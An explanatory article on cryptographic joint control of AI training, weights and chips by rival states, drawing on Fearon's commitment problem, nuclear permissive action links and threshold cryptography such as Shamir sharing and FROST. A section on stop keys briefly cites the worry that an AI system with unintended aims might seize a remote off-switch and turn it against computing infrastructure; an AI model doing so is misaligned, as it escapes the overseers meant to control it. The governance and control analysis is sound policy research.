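# Cryptographic joint control of AI systems and compute through shared keys

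## What would it mean for rivals to hold an AI system jointly?

Under joint control of an AI system, two or more parties, called keyholders, each hold a secret key, and an act that matters to all of them can happen only if enough of them use their keys to consent. The act might be starting a training run, unlocking a finished model, or continuing to operate a data center. Keyholders are usually states, but they could also be companies, regulators or international bodies. Joint control uses cryptography for a purpose drawn from arms control, which is to let parties who distrust each other make agreements about AI that rest on more than signed promises.

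Joint control remains a proposal, and as of April 2026 nobody was publicly known to have built such a lock for a training run. There is current interest in enforceable deals, though. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) covered an essay calling for the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown" in the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

### The commitment problem

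The underlying difficulty is older than AI. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war destroys things both sides value, so some peaceful division would leave both better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them will later have a motive to break it and no higher authority can hold it to its word. A shift in the balance of power is enough to create that motive, even if neither side hides anything or changes its aims.

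In Fearon's model, states A and B divide something worth 1 in every period. A demands a share, and B either accepts or fights. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. A's chance of winning is p₁ today and a higher p₂ from tomorrow. Both sides discount each later period by a factor δ, and war costs B c. From tomorrow A will demand p₂ + c(1 − δ), the most that B would concede rather than fight. Fearon shows that even if A demands nothing today, B does better by attacking at once whenever δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². Roughly, this condition holds when B's coming decline is large compared with what a war would cost it.

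In an invented example, δ is 0.9, war costs B half of one period's stake, and A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If B gives way, it gets at most the whole stake today and 5 percent in every later period, worth 1.45 in all. If B attacks today, it expects 4.5. An even split that lasted forever would be worth 5 to each, which is better than war for both, but A would have reason to abandon it once its chance of winning reached 0.9. B knows this, so A cannot credibly promise to keep the split.

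The prospect of future dealings does not always help either. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation cannot deter them if the victim would not survive to retaliate. Powell (2006) argued that the same basic mechanism operates in preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over things that shift future bargaining power. A dispute over the right to carry out a very large AI training run looks like an example of the last kind.

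*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. Its author thinks it more likely than not that a country which develops superintelligence alone will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that the rest of the world cannot constrain it. The country could then ignore any treaties it had signed beforehand. The probability is one person's guess, but the argument doesn't depend much on it, since a rival may find even a modest chance of permanent subjection intolerable. More hopefully, the essay argues that rivals may not object to the superintelligence itself. If the leading country could guarantee that it would leave them alone and share the wealth, they would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war.

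A joint lock is an attempt to provide that guarantee. Each party gives up the ability to use the system alone, so its good intentions matter less. In Fearon's terms, the lock would keep A's odds from jumping to p₂ unless B agreed. This works only if each party remains unable to use the system alone for as long as it is tempted to. If A can use its new strength to break the lock, or can build a second, unlocked system, B is back to relying on a promise.

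### What there is to lock

Current AI models are neural networks, and developing one produces a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a program passes enormous quantities of data through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network performs well. A training run is one complete training job. At the frontier, a run uses thousands of AI chips linked in a data centre, often for months. AI chips are processors specialised for the kind of arithmetic that training requires. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. A developer can run many copies of the same model at once.

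A model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for governing AI through hardware because chips are physical objects from an extremely concentrated supply chain, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and hard to control.

An encryption key is a secret number that turns scrambled data back into readable data, and without it encrypted weights are useless. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone can check with the matching public key. A chip that stores the public key can therefore verify that a permission came from the keyholder. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with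 the same hash. A keyholder who approves a training run would probably sign a hash of the program and its settings, so that the approval applies only to that exact job.

Proposals for joint control would place the lock on one of four things:

- the weights, to prevent any one party from taking a usable copy of the model;
- the training run, to prevent anyone from creating the model without the others' consent;
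- the chips, to prevent their owner from computing at scale, on this model or any other, once permission lapses;
- the use of the finished model, to prevent it from serving requests that the keyholders have not allowed.

Which of these matters most depends on what the rivals fear. Locking a model's weights doesn't stop a party from secretly training a second model. A lock on training would prevent this if it covered all the chips capable of training one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie and colleagues, describes a simple example in which an additional processor attached to each AI chip would block any operation that took a training run past an agreed amount of computation. The same processor could block further training if the developer had skipped a required safety evaluation.

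But controlling training alone is becoming less effective. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that developers can now get more capability out of a model after training, for instance by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers. He suggests that a capability which would take 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ if the developer spends more compute on inference, so a limit on training could miss it. Ansari also surveys twenty mechanisms for controlling inference. Fifteen rest on technology already in commercial use, but he rates none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, which is the case that matters between rivals.

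Locking the chips would restrict both training and inference, but it would also restrict harmless work. In one version that Sastry and colleagues describe, each chip carries a signed licence that a regulator renews periodically. A chip whose licence has expired slows down or stops, whether its owner is training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather.

### Starting, stopping and steering

With a start key, the system cannot start until the keyholders consent. In the strictest arrangement all of them must sign, so each has a veto. A looser one sets a threshold, written k-of-n, so that any k of the n keyholders can proceed together but fewer cannot. With five keyholders and a threshold of three, three can go ahead over the objections of two, and blocking takes three refusals. Two rivals on their own can only choose between requiring both signatures, which gives each a veto, and requiring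 one, which lets either act without the other.

A stop key lets any one holder halt a system that is already running. If the key works by sending an order to halt, whoever controls the building can cut the cable before the order arrives. If the system runs only while the holder keeps renewing a permission, it stops when the renewals stop, and cutting the cable only makes it stop sooner. The lapsing licence works this second way. It also makes the distinction between start and stop keys less clear, because a start permission that expires every week is in effect a stop key with a delay of up to a week.

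Choosing between start keys and stop keys partly means choosing which mistakes to tolerate. Start keys make it more likely that a system stays off when it should run, and Sastry and colleagues worry that vetoes could give each holder enormous power and block desirable progress. With stop keys, the most nervous or hostile holder can shut the system down for everyone who depends on it. Sastry and colleagues add that hackers, or even an AI system with unintended aims, might gain control of a remote off-switch and use it against the computing infrastructure.

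A keyholder can approve or refuse a specified act, but cannot use the key to make the model honest or to make it serve one government's aims over another's. Rivals could attach conditions to their consent, such as a passed evaluation or a cap on computation, but these limit what may run without determining what the system does once it is running. Two governments could share flawless control over whether a model operates and still have no agreed way to decide what to ask of it.

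A signed hash shows which program the parties approved, but not whether that program is safe. To vote sensibly, keyholders need to know the relevant facts about the training run, some of which are commercial or state secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggest that zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it, might eventually ease this problem, and they call for more research.

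### Why the two-person rule is an imperfect model

Joint control by rivals is mechanically similar to the two-person rule but politically quite different. Under that rule, a critical act such as a missile launch requires two authorised people to be present and agree.

Rival states that jointly hold an AI system have no common superior, unlike two officers who must act together to launch a missile. The officers' organisation chose them, owns the equipment, and can replace an officer who falls ill, punish one who cheats, or redesign the lock. The two-person rule protects that organisation against a deranged, careless or bribed member. Among rival states, if a keyholder stops responding, nobody has the authority to appoint another. The data centre must also sit on somebody's territory, quite possibly behind guards who answer to one of the keyholders, so the party best placed to break the lock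 may be one of those it is meant to restrain.

Rivals have cooperated on locks before, in a more limited way. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) recount in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. The designs could help each side guard its own arsenal, but they did not give either side a key to the other's, which joint control would require.

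### Origin and status

The usual reference for the idea is a short passage on "multiparty control" in a February 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues. They imagine several parties sharing control of a metaphorical "start switch" for large training runs through digital votes and vetoes. Chips would start a job only after all the parties had cryptographically signed it. They present this as speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios, and they say they differ considerably about which of the paper's mechanisms are desirable at all. For a domestic version, they suggest that regulators, independent auditors or an international body could hold the control rights.

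Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, took up the mechanism a few months later and described it as "akin to distributing a veto". In his scheme, it is one of several hardware features that chip-producing states could require under an agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its immediate benefit is that smuggled chips would be of little use without the necessary approvals. Belfield calls a joint AI project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable", citing the strategic value of frontier AI and the risk of espionage and model theft. Well-protected weights would help address the worry about theft but would do less about the strategic value, which is the harder objection.

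Neither text is mainly about adversaries sharing control of a single system, and using the mechanism between rivals requires more of it than its early proponents did. Petrie and colleagues come closer with their suggestion that chips would need operating licences approved by all, or a majority, of a defined set of governments.

Some of the techniques needed for joint control are already in use. Companies that safeguard cryptocurrency split signing keys among several parties so that none of them ever holds the whole key. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes this as the most widely deployed use of this kind of cryptography in blockchain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has run a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using techniques that let parties pool confidential material for one approved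 purpose, in that case a safety evaluation. Both are useful precedents for parts of the design, but neither involved thousands of chips held by a hostile state.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) gives the most direct assessment of the whole. This review of twenty hardware mechanisms, published five months before Ansari's paper on inference, rates multiparty control of training runs "speculative", the lowest of four grades, reserved for concepts without a clear path to implementation. It states that no prototype exists, but its ratings rest on published work and so would not reflect a secret government project. The questions it lists as open are fairly basic: how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories, what happens when one does not respond, and how much the approvals would delay the start of a run.

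## How did locks on nuclear weapons divide control?

Nuclear weapons are the longest-running case of states using hardware, as well as orders and treaties, to make a dangerous act depend on more than one party's consent. In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting its weapons in Europe with permissive action links (PALs), which block arming until someone enters the right code. An allied air force could then keep an American bomb on its own aircraft while the United States kept the ability to arm it. PALs and the arrangements around them divided control between allies, and between a government and its own troops. Rivals sharing an AI system would need a lock that works between adversaries, and the nuclear record includes almost no examples of one.

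### American weapons in allied hands

In the 1950s American planners feared a massive Soviet armoured invasion of Western Europe, but keeping enough American troops there to stop one was not politically feasible. NATO, the Western military alliance, relied instead on nuclear weapons, including artillery shells and land mines for use near the front. Under American law only the president could authorise their use. But allied crews flew some of the aircraft that carried them, and in some places there was very little to prevent a pilot from using a bomb without authorisation.

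Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy saw this when they toured the storage sites with Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. At one airbase, a young American soldier was guarding German fighter-bombers that carried American nuclear weapons. According to Gizmodo, Agnew later recalled asking the soldier what he would do if the pilots ran out and prepared to take off without permission. The soldier wasn't sure, so Agnew advised him to shoot at the weapons.

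The committee then asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the weapons on allied aircraft, according to a collection of declassified documents that OpEdNews reprinted. The collection also describes the Partridge report, a review that followed a request from President Kennedy in August 1961. The reviewers thought the safeguards on weapons under American control were adequate but recommended steps to prevent anyone from seizing weapons assigned to allied forces.

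Much of the military opposed the locks. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, the computer scientist Bellovin (2004) gives two reasons: officers resented the suggestion that they could not be trusted, and they feared that a lock might fail when they needed the weapon. In *When your security is too secure*, Bellovin (2025) adds that senior generals thought Kennedy too young, inexperienced and liberal, and took his order as a sign that he distrusted them. The military eventually came to support the locks because they made it possible to place weapons near the front with less risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

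In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962), issued on 6 June, Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out five options a week earlier. The smallest covered Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the allied aircraft on highest alert. Kennedy chose the largest, which Wiesner expected to cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

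Wiesner's memorandum is useful for thinking about locks in general because he separated four aims, each technically harder than the one before:

- stopping a single psychotic individual from using a weapon;
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or in combat;
- making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it by force.

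He thought that existing safeguards already met the first aim at least partly, and that the available equipment would deter unauthorised use by the troops holding the weapons. The equipment could not meet the last aim, which would require engineers to develop weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock. The early PALs were therefore not expected to withstand a foreign state that had the weapon and plenty of time.

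Wiesner also noted that any level of command could hold the codes. In an emergency, the government could release them to the American custodian beside the weapon, restoring the readiness and control that had existed before the locks. The same locks could therefore give the president a veto or almost no control, depending on who held the codes.

### What is publicly known about the mechanism

The first locks were simple. Engineers planned to cover the arming-plug socket on some bombs with a mechanical combination lock and store the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. They would store the plugs for some short-range missiles and artillery shells the same way. Larger missile warheads and other bombs would get an electromechanical lock that kept the weapon from working until someone entered a preset number.

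Early electromechanical PALs took four-digit codes, and later ones take 6 or 12 digits. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so someone trying one every five seconds could try them all in about 14 hours. Longer codes and limits on the number of attempts both make guessing harder. According to Bellovin, a modern weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong entries. If it allowed ten attempts, a number chosen here only for illustration, a thief would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a six-digit code.

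Some mechanical locks also let two people each know half of the combination. This is a crude way to split a secret, because someone who knows two of four digits needs at most 100 guesses to find the other two. Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference site on weapons design, describes PALs as requiring two different codes, entered at or near the same time, so that nobody can arm a weapon alone.

Instead of guessing the code, a thief could try to wire around the lock. This was difficult but possible with early PALs. Designers tried to hinder it by burying the lock inside the weapon and putting false markings on parts to mislead anyone without the manual. Later weapons have a tamper-resistant skin, and breaking through it disables the weapon until it is rebuilt at the factory. Bellovin concludes that the newest type of PAL does not appear possible to bypass, though he has never held a security clearance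 and works entirely from public documents.

A lock also has to control something the weapon cannot work without. In a 1961 prototype design, a decoder deep inside the weapon interrupted circuits needed for arming and completed them only when it received the right signal. An attacker could not learn the code by studying the decoder, and could not arm the weapon without those circuits. The general lesson Bellovin draws for computer security is to find the one path that every use must take and block it.

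How modern PALs do this is classified. Bellovin infers from several sources that they control the high-voltage path to the detonators. He suggests that the first ones used rotors like those in Second World War cipher machines, and that newer ones use a microprocessor to operate the switches. He also describes another hypothetical design, in which the weapon stores its detonation timing in encrypted form and the code decrypts it. A thief who removed this lock would still lack information that the weapon needs. But Bellovin finds no published evidence for this design, and he doubts that the detonators' timing is complicated enough to be worth hiding.

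Jim Frazer, a retired chief cryptographer of the US National Security Agency, claimed that Kennedy's order led the agency to invent public-key cryptography, the basis of digital signatures, in the 1960s. Academic researchers published the idea in the 1970s. Bellovin, who recounts Frazer's claim, could not confirm it. He hypothesizes that the need to authenticate arming codes led the agency to digital signatures. He finds no sign that PALs themselves use public keys, and thinks it improbable because their codes are too short. A prototype that did use public keys existed by the late 1980s but never entered service.

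### Two officers and a launch order

The Minuteman, an American intercontinental missile based in underground silos, used a different combination of controls. Two officers sat in a bunker some distance from the missiles. According to the National Park Service's biography of Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, his bunker was responsible for 10 missiles and had backup responsibility for 40 more.

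Since 1977 the procedure has worked roughly as follows:

1. A launch order reaches the bunker as a coded message. It contains an authentication code, which shows that the order is genuine, and an unlock code for the missiles.
2. The officers open a safe that has two locks. Each officer can open only one. They take out a sealed envelope and compare the code inside with the one in the order, and both must agree that the order is valid.
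3. They dial the unlock code into a row of thumbwheels and turn a switch. This "enables" the missiles, meaning that the missiles will now accept a launch command.
4. Each officer puts a launch key into a separate slot. The slots are several metres apart, and the officers must turn both keys within a few seconds of each other.
5. The crew of a second bunker verifies the order and turns its own two keys.

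Steps 2, 4 and 5 are the two-person rule, with a second crew added as a further check. Four officers who agreed with each other could complete these steps, but they still could not launch without the unlock code, which comes from higher command.

Neither control restrains the president. The officers check that an order is authentic but have no role in judging whether it is wise. In the American system, the president alone makes the decision and control is divided among the people who carry it out, whereas rival states sharing control would have to divide the decision itself.

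The two-person rule also depended on people following it. Bellovin has read that launch officers independently worked out how one person could turn both keys, by fastening a spoon to one key and pulling it with a string while turning the other by hand. Blair (2015) writes that crew members routinely slept on duty in violation of the rule and that the Air Force knowingly ignored it. These accounts come from a researcher and a former officer who became a prominent critic, but both practices are plausible among people working 24-hour shifts underground.

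### Dual keys and the Multilateral Force

Britain and the United States went further by giving both governments a physical part in the same launch. British prime ministers had sought a voice in American decisions on nuclear use since early in the Korean War, according to a National Security Archive collection on the two countries' understandings. They obtained written agreements on consultation and, for one type of missile, a key.

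Between 1959 and 1963 the Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles from bases in England, while the United States kept custody of the warheads. A British officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. The British alone could at most launch a missile that would not produce a nuclear explosion, and the Americans alone could arm the warhead but could not launch it. Canada accepted a dual-key arrangement in 1963 for American warheads on its Bomarc anti-aircraft missiles.

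Thor was a 2-of-2 system, but its lock was quite weak. British forces surrounded the American officers and could presumably have taken the key if their government had decided to betray its closest ally. The arrangement's security depended on the British having strong reasons not to do so.

Joint control was also meant to help Britain and the United States act together quickly, as well as to restrain each other. Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, describes an agreement that two officials, Murphy and Dean, negotiated for President Eisenhower and Prime Minister Macmillan to ensure that British nuclear forces and American ones based in Britain would go into action against the Soviet Union "with the minimum delay". The two governments shared an enemy and a war plan. Each also had nuclear weapons that did not need the other's key, so losing the use of Thor would not have left either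 defenceless.

The Multilateral Force, which American officials first proposed in 1960, was a more ambitious plan that was never carried out. In the version under discussion by 1963, NATO members would jointly own 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris nuclear missiles, with sailors from several countries on every ship. Mixed crews would have made it difficult for any one country to take a ship and its missiles. The US Navy tested a mixed crew on a destroyer, and it worked well enough.

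Agreeing on who could fire the missiles was harder. If every member had a veto, West Germany could block a launch but not force one, which was little help to an ally that mainly worried Washington might hesitate to defend it. If a majority could order a launch, the United States might be drawn into a nuclear war that its president had voted against. American officials would not give up their veto, and the members never agreed on a formula.

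The prospect of any German access to nuclear weapons, less than 20 years after the Second World War, also alarmed the Soviets, as Bellovin (2004) stresses in *The secret code is 00000000*. France opposed the plan and Britain was unenthusiastic. President Johnson stopped pressing for it at the end of 1964, and it faded away. The joint force failed largely over the voting rule, a problem that engineering could not solve.

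### Slow deployment and a code of eight zeros

Installing PALs took much longer than Wiesner had estimated. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, some weapons in Europe had them, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not. Kennedy had the military instruct its commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission. The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme top priority.

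Even so, in 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger discovered that many battlefield nuclear weapons in Europe still had no PALs. He learned this during a confrontation between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, when some of their commanders wanted the American weapons stored on their soil. Installing the rest of the PALs took two more years. As late as 1981, about half the PALs were still mechanical combination locks.

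The Navy resisted these locks the longest, and had better reasons than most. Enemy troops were unlikely to capture a submarine's missiles, and getting a code to a submerged submarine is difficult. Bellovin notes that extremely low frequency radio, which reaches submarines at depth, carries about one bit a minute. At that rate, a 12-digit code, which contains about 40 bits, would take about 40 minutes to send. Submarine missiles did not get a comparable control until 1997.

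The best-known failure concerns the Minuteman missiles. Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, describes a conversation in which Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, said he had personally seen to the installation of locks on the Minuteman force. McNamara was "absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set every lock to 00000000. Crews had a checklist item to confirm that nobody had accidentally dialled in another digit. In Blair's account, the command worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock interfering with an authorised one.

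The Air Force denied it. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (January 2014) reported that the military had told a congressional committee that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile.

Blair replied a year later with documents. A technical manual in force in 1973 has the eight thumbwheels set to zeros under normal conditions. The launch checklist has a step for turning the enabling switch but none for entering a code first. An instruction to insert an unlock code appears only in the March 1978 manual. Blair also quotes the Strategic Air Command's declassified history for 1977, which describes a plan to remove the enable code from the launch centres and send it with the launch order instead.

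That last document is hard to reconcile with the impression the Air Force gave, because if the command had to remove the code from the bunkers in 1977, the crews must have had it until then. The Air Force's sentence might still be narrowly true, for example if it meant that no crew had ever enabled a missile for a real launch. But Blair's evidence looks much stronger on the main question of whether crews needed a code from outside.

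Bellovin accepts Blair's account of the zeros but argues that they were not PAL codes. A PAL is part of the warhead and sits behind its tamper-resistant barrier. The Minuteman panel was a "use control system", which governs the missile. Such a system would not stop thieves from detonating a warhead they had removed from its missile. PALs were also meant for weapons that allies held or enemies might capture, while the Minuteman controls were for the launch crews. The Defense Department had considered PALs for these missiles, but in *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) it put off the decision until a feasibility study was complete.

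The distinction makes the episode a poor argument against PALs, but it still illustrates what can happen when the organisation that a lock is meant to restrain also chooses the code. The hardware was in place, the secretary of defense believed that it worked, and nothing visible outside the bunkers would have shown that he was wrong.

Accounts differ on why the command finally changed course. Blair had left the Air Force in 1974 and begun pressing it to consider terrorists seizing a launch centre, and in 1977 he published an article on the danger. Bellovin credits him with forcing the change. But according to the official history that Blair himself quotes, the command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, which meant letting one officer sleep while the other kept watch. With only one person awake, the two-person rule no longer offered much protection, so a code from outside had to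 take its place. Both pressures could have contributed to the change.

### Did adversaries ever share a lock?

The United States offered the Soviet Union the technology. Bellovin dates the offer to 1971 and reports that the Soviets declined, preferring a system of "people watching people who watched still other people". The military, the KGB and a political officer all took part in controlling the weapons. Bucknall and colleagues place the sharing of basic PAL designs in the early 1960s, but they may be describing an earlier and more general exchange. Some evidence suggests that the Soviets later built their own technical controls.

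Other states had similar dealings with the United States. French scientists described their designs to American counterparts, who told them when they were on the wrong track. This practice, known as "negative guidance", let the Americans help without handing over designs. China asked for help in the early 1990s, but the Clinton administration refused because it feared that helping would reveal too much about American weapons. Pakistan worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling its arsenal. In all these cases, as with the Soviet offer, each state would have locked only its own weapons.

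Ukraine came closer to divided control after the Soviet Union collapsed. It had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory but did not have operational control, because the weapons depended on locks and a command system that Russia controlled. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give the weapons up. The arrangement resulted from the Soviet collapse rather than a plan for joint control, and neither Ukraine nor Russia wanted to keep it.

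There seems to be no public record of two adversaries deliberately holding keys to the same nuclear weapon. This is unsurprising, because a state keeps nuclear weapons largely to deter its enemies, and a weapon whose use an enemy can veto does not deter that enemy. Joint control makes more sense for something that both sides want to use for purposes other than deterring each other, as they might with AI.

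### Why locks suited warheads

PALs benefited from four properties of the weapons they protected, most of which an AI system in use lacks. First, a warhead does nothing until someone arms it, and it cannot search for a flaw in its own lock or persuade an officer to reveal the code. It also has no everyday work to do. A locked bomb can sit in a bunker for ten years without depriving anyone of a service, so the lock causes almost no inconvenience until the owner wants to use the bomb.

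No one can copy a warhead. A thief who defeats the lock on one bomb gains only that bomb, and the owner can discover the theft by counting the rest. This also makes self-disabling weapons an effective defence, because a thief who ruins the weapon has no second copy to practise on, and an owner with thousands of weapons can do without one.

A warhead is used once, so its keyholders have a single decision to make. The lock has to keep working until they release the code, but they don't need a way to supervise the weapon or withdraw their consent after it explodes.

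Finally, the keyholders know beforehand what the weapon does. Its designers can state the approximate size of the explosion, and military planners choose the target. A president deciding whether to release the code may still have no idea how the war will end.

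## How can a key be split so that no party can use it alone?

Since 1979, cryptographers have had a way to split a key into shares that lets a group choose how many keyholders must cooperate to use it. Anyone with fewer shares than that learns nothing about the key. This is better than simply cutting the key into pieces, as the Americans did when they gave two people half a combination each. Each half reveals part of the secret, and if either half is lost, the lock can't be opened.

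### Shamir's secret sharing

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock, and each of the other six scientists must have that key. There are 462 groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

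Shamir's scheme uses geometry instead of locks. Two points determine a line, but many lines pass through any single point. To share a secret so that any two people can recover it, a dealer draws a line with a random slope that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, then gives each person a different point on the line. For a threshold of three, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a threshold of k requires a polynomial of degree k − 1.

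The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number. Real systems use enormous primes, but 17 is enough to show the method. Suppose the secret is 7 and the random slope is 5, so the line is f(x) = 7 + 5x. The three shares are:

- f(1) = 12
- f(2) = 17, which leaves remainder 0
- f(3) = 22, which leaves remainder 5

The first and third keyholders can recover the secret together. The line goes from 12 at x = 1 to 5 at x = 3, a change of −7, which is the same as 10 modulo 17. This change happens over two steps, so the slope is 10 / 2 = 5. Going back one step from the first share gives the secret, 12 − 5 = 7.

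The first keyholder knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves remainder 12 when divided by 17. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 12. If the secret were 16, the slope would be 13, because 16 + 13 = 29, which leaves remainder 12. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 are still equally likely. The remainders are essential because, with ordinary whole numbers and positive slopes, a keyholder with a share of 12 could infer that the secret was less than 12.

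Shamir points out that a share is no longer than the secret itself, and that the dealer can create more shares later without changing the existing ones. The dealer can also give some people more shares than others. With a threshold of three, a company could give its president three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one. States could use the same method to give themselves unequal votes.

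### What the secrecy rests on

Unlimited computing power doesn't help someone with too few shares. In the example, they could list all 17 candidates instantly, but their share gives them no way to tell which is right.

Digital signatures and public-key encryption have no such guarantee. In many of these systems, the secret key is a number s and the public key is K = gˢ, where g is a publicly known element of a large mathematical group. Computing K from s is quick, but recovering s from K means solving the discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible for today's computers in well-chosen groups. Nobody has proved this, and a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve the problem.

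An attacker with enough computing power could therefore ignore the shares and calculate the signing key from the public key. If a shared key encrypts a file, the attacker could similarly attack the encryption instead of the shares. Secret sharing stops a keyholder from deriving the key from its own share, but it doesn't strengthen the rest of the system.

### Creating a key that nobody has held

Shamir's scheme is vulnerable at two points when rivals use it, because the dealer knows the secret at the start and somebody has to reassemble it at the end. Shamir imagined a company machine that accepts any three executives' cards, rebuilds the signature key, signs a cheque, then destroys the key. Executives of one company might trust the machine to destroy the key, but rival governments would each worry that it had kept a copy for the other side.

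Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, in *REACTIVE*, review how electronic voting systems do this. Voters encrypt their ballots with a joint public key, and trustees have to cooperate to decrypt the result. In the simplest version, each trustee picks a secret number, such as a, and publishes the matching public value, gᵃ. Multiplying the public values gives the joint public key. With three trustees, this is gᵃ × gᵇ × gᶜ = gᵃ⁺ᵇ⁺ᶜ, so the joint secret is a + b + c, which nobody calculates. All the trustees must take part in decryption.

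To get a lower threshold, each keyholder acts as a dealer for its own number and sends one share to each of the others. Everyone then adds up the shares they have, including the one they dealt to themselves. In this example, keyholders A, B and C pick the secret numbers 4, 9 and 11 and draw a random line through each:

| Line | A's share (x = 1) | B's share (x = 2) | C's share (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
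| A draws 4 + 2x | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| B draws 9 + x | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| C draws 11 + 2x | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Total, modulo 17 | 12 | 0 | 5 |

The three lines add up to 24 + 5x, which is 7 + 5x modulo 17. A, B and C now hold the same shares as before, but no dealer gave them out and nobody has seen the secret, 7.

A dishonest participant could send shares that don't lie on a single line, so different pairs of keyholders would recover different secrets. To prevent this, each participant publishes g raised to each coefficient of its line, which lets the others check their shares without learning the line. Cryptographers call this verifiable secret sharing.

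C could also cheat by announcing its public value last. It waits for A and B to publish K_A and K_B, picks a key pair with public key K*, and announces K* ÷ (K_A × K_B). The product of all three values is then K*, and only C knows the secret behind it. But C does not know the secret number behind the value it announced, so the others can block the attack by requiring each party to prove that it knows the secret number behind its own value.

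Benaloh and colleagues show that a version of this attack works against a well-known protocol by Torben Pedersen when most of the participants are dishonest. In their example, decryption requires all three trustees, and two of them cheat. All of the honest trustee's checks pass, yet one of the cheaters knows the entire key. An earlier published proof was supposed to show that the protocol was safe for any threshold. The documentation for Belenios, a voting system, relied on that proof, but the software happened to include an extra check that stops the attack.

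Pedersen designed his protocol for an honest majority, which two rivals sharing a key can never count on. They would need one of the corrected versions, and preferably their own experts to examine it. According to Benaloh and colleagues, the simple protocol, which requires every trustee to cooperate, takes about a dozen lines of Python, and a knowledgeable trustee can review it during the key ceremony. But the threshold version needs several rounds of private messages, and even an expert might be uncomfortable reviewing it on the spot.

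### Signing without rebuilding the key

Threshold signatures address the other moment when the key is vulnerable. The best-known recent scheme is FROST, which produces Schnorr signatures, a standard type of digital signature. Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg introduced it in 2020, and the Internet Research Task Force published a specification for it, RFC 9591, in 2024.

To make a Schnorr signature, a single signer picks a fresh random number r, computes R = gʳ, and hashes R together with the public key and the message to get a number c. The signer then calculates z = r + cs, where the random r keeps z from revealing s. The signature consists of R and z, and anyone can verify it by checking that gᶻ = R × Kᶜ.

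This formula is easy to divide up because s appears only in a sum. Suppose A and C want to sign using their shares, 12 and 5. Each multiplies its share by a public weight that depends only on who is taking part. For the points x = 1 and x = 3 the weights are 10 and 8, and 10 × 12 + 8 × 5 = 160, which is 7 modulo 17. They could recover the key this way, but instead each hides its own term behind a random number. Say that A picks 3, C picks 6 and the hash gives c = 2:

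- A sends 3 + 2 × 10 × 12 = 243, which leaves remainder 5.
- C sends 6 + 2 × 8 × 5 = 86, which leaves remainder 1.
- The sum is 6.

Someone who held the whole key and picked r = 9 would calculate 9 + 2 × 7 = 23, which also leaves remainder 6. A and C have produced the same signature without showing each other their shares, and the whole key has never existed on any machine.

FROST itself is slightly more complicated, because each signer uses two random numbers to prevent a forgery that a dishonest signer could otherwise carry out by running many signings at once. If one signer sends a bad value, the attempt fails, but the others can identify that signer and try again without it, as long as enough of them remain. RFC 9591 does not cover distributed key generation, so rivals would have to add that themselves.

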